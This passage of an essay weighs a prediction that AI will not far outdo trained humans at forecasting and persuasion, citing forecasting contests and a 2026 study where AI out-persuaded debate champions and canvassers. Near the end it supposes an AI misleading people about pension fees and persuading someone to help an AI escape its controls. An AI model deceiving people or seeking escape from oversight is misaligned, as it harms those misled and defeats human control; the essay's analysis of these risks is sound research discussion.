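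The questions covered up to four months and included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Hindustan Times doesn't give the number of questions. The human entrants competed as individuals and weren't necessarily the world's best, though some forecasters use AI for research. With hundreds of entrants, luck also strongly affects who comes first. So the Cup is good evidence that an AI can beat most serious human forecasters, but it didn't test whether AI can beat a trained team.

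The forecasting half of the prediction has held so far, because AI has roughly matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. All of these contests also mix geopolitics with other subjects, so an AI could do worse than people on elections, better on oil prices, and still tie overall.

The trend looks worse for the prediction than the latest result does, because the bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year. If they stop improving now, that will suggest people were near the limit. The prediction will have failed if later bots beat the professionals by as much as the professionals beat the bots in 2025. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to tell which is happening.

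### Beyond standard questions

The tie may not extend to other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, lists several that researchers have barely tested. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Governments often need such forecasts before they make decisions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters. Forecasts over decades are harder to test because the results take that long to arrive.

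Both people and AIs seem to have been well short of the limit in forecasting at least one subject, AI progress. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Once OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared, that forecast would have scored about 0.90, where lower is better, while a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. A good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky with a 5 percent forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that someone could have done better with the same information. However, forecasts about AI are so closely related that these errors may amount to a single mistake.

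Even if forecasting accuracy has a ceiling close to the human level, AI could still make far more forecasts than any human team because it is faster and cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. At those prices, a ministry with 1,000 questions would pay over $10 million to superforecasters or a few thousand dollars to FutureSearch. With the AI, it could also update every answer each morning.

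### Debate champions and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

Three of the experiments were about political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a randomly assigned text conversation, either with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, or with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the position again.

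The researchers helped the debaters, who included four world champions, by letting them choose the issues everyone would argue about, paying each of them for about eight hours of preparation, and offering bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
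| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Each of these leads is unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

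The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and looked up what the AI would have written instead. They improved by 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Go professionals improved after superhuman programs arrived, but they had years to learn from those programs. Eight hours is a short test of whether persuaders could do the same.

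The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims was a good predictor of how much people changed their minds.

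That tie partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since it suggests that good debaters use each sentence about as well as AI does. But they had expected AI to pull far ahead mainly in tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess, and persuasion in text conversations seems to be one of those tasks. The experiment also blocked copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers, a simple tool that might have helped them close some of the gap.

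The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

### Whether a donation is against the giver's interest

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

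The prediction is more naturally about cases in which someone would be worse off by their own standards, such as signing away their savings or helping an AI escape its controls. The donation experiment barely tests this. Giving money away goes against self-interest only in the narrow sense that buying a friend a coffee does, and someone who cares about children in poverty and gives them 20 pence is acting on their own values and probably won't regret it. The other three experiments don't test the prediction, because agreeing more with a policy isn't acting against one's interests.

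So these experiments don't directly test the persuasion half of the prediction, but they do weaken the reason behind it. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in general, AI shouldn't have beaten debate champions so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that people resist much harder when they have something to lose, and that a technique that shifts opinions by 13 points may not get people to give up any money.

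That defence is less secure when people are misled, because they can only resist acting against their interests if they know what those interests are. Hackenburg and colleagues report that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally persuasive. An AI that misled people about the fees on a pension might therefore meet no resistance.

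Researchers could test this directly and safely. They could give each participant £10 and a choice between two accounts, one clearly worse than the other, and pay trained persuaders for every participant who chose the worse one. An AI would get the same instructions. Afterwards the researchers would explain the deception and pay everyone as if they had chosen the better account. If the AI misled far more people than the trained persuaders did, that would refute the prediction, at least for small sums.

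Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in September 2025, before any of these results. They said that new breakthroughs shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because it depends on how slowly AI changes society rather than on what AI can do. That reasoning applies to their wider thesis but not to this prediction, which is about performance. They also noted that AI hadn't manipulated elections in the way many people had expected.

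Part of the explanation may be that people have to listen before they can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to a stranger about policy for 15 minutes, and a political campaign can rarely hold a voter's attention for that long. But hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.
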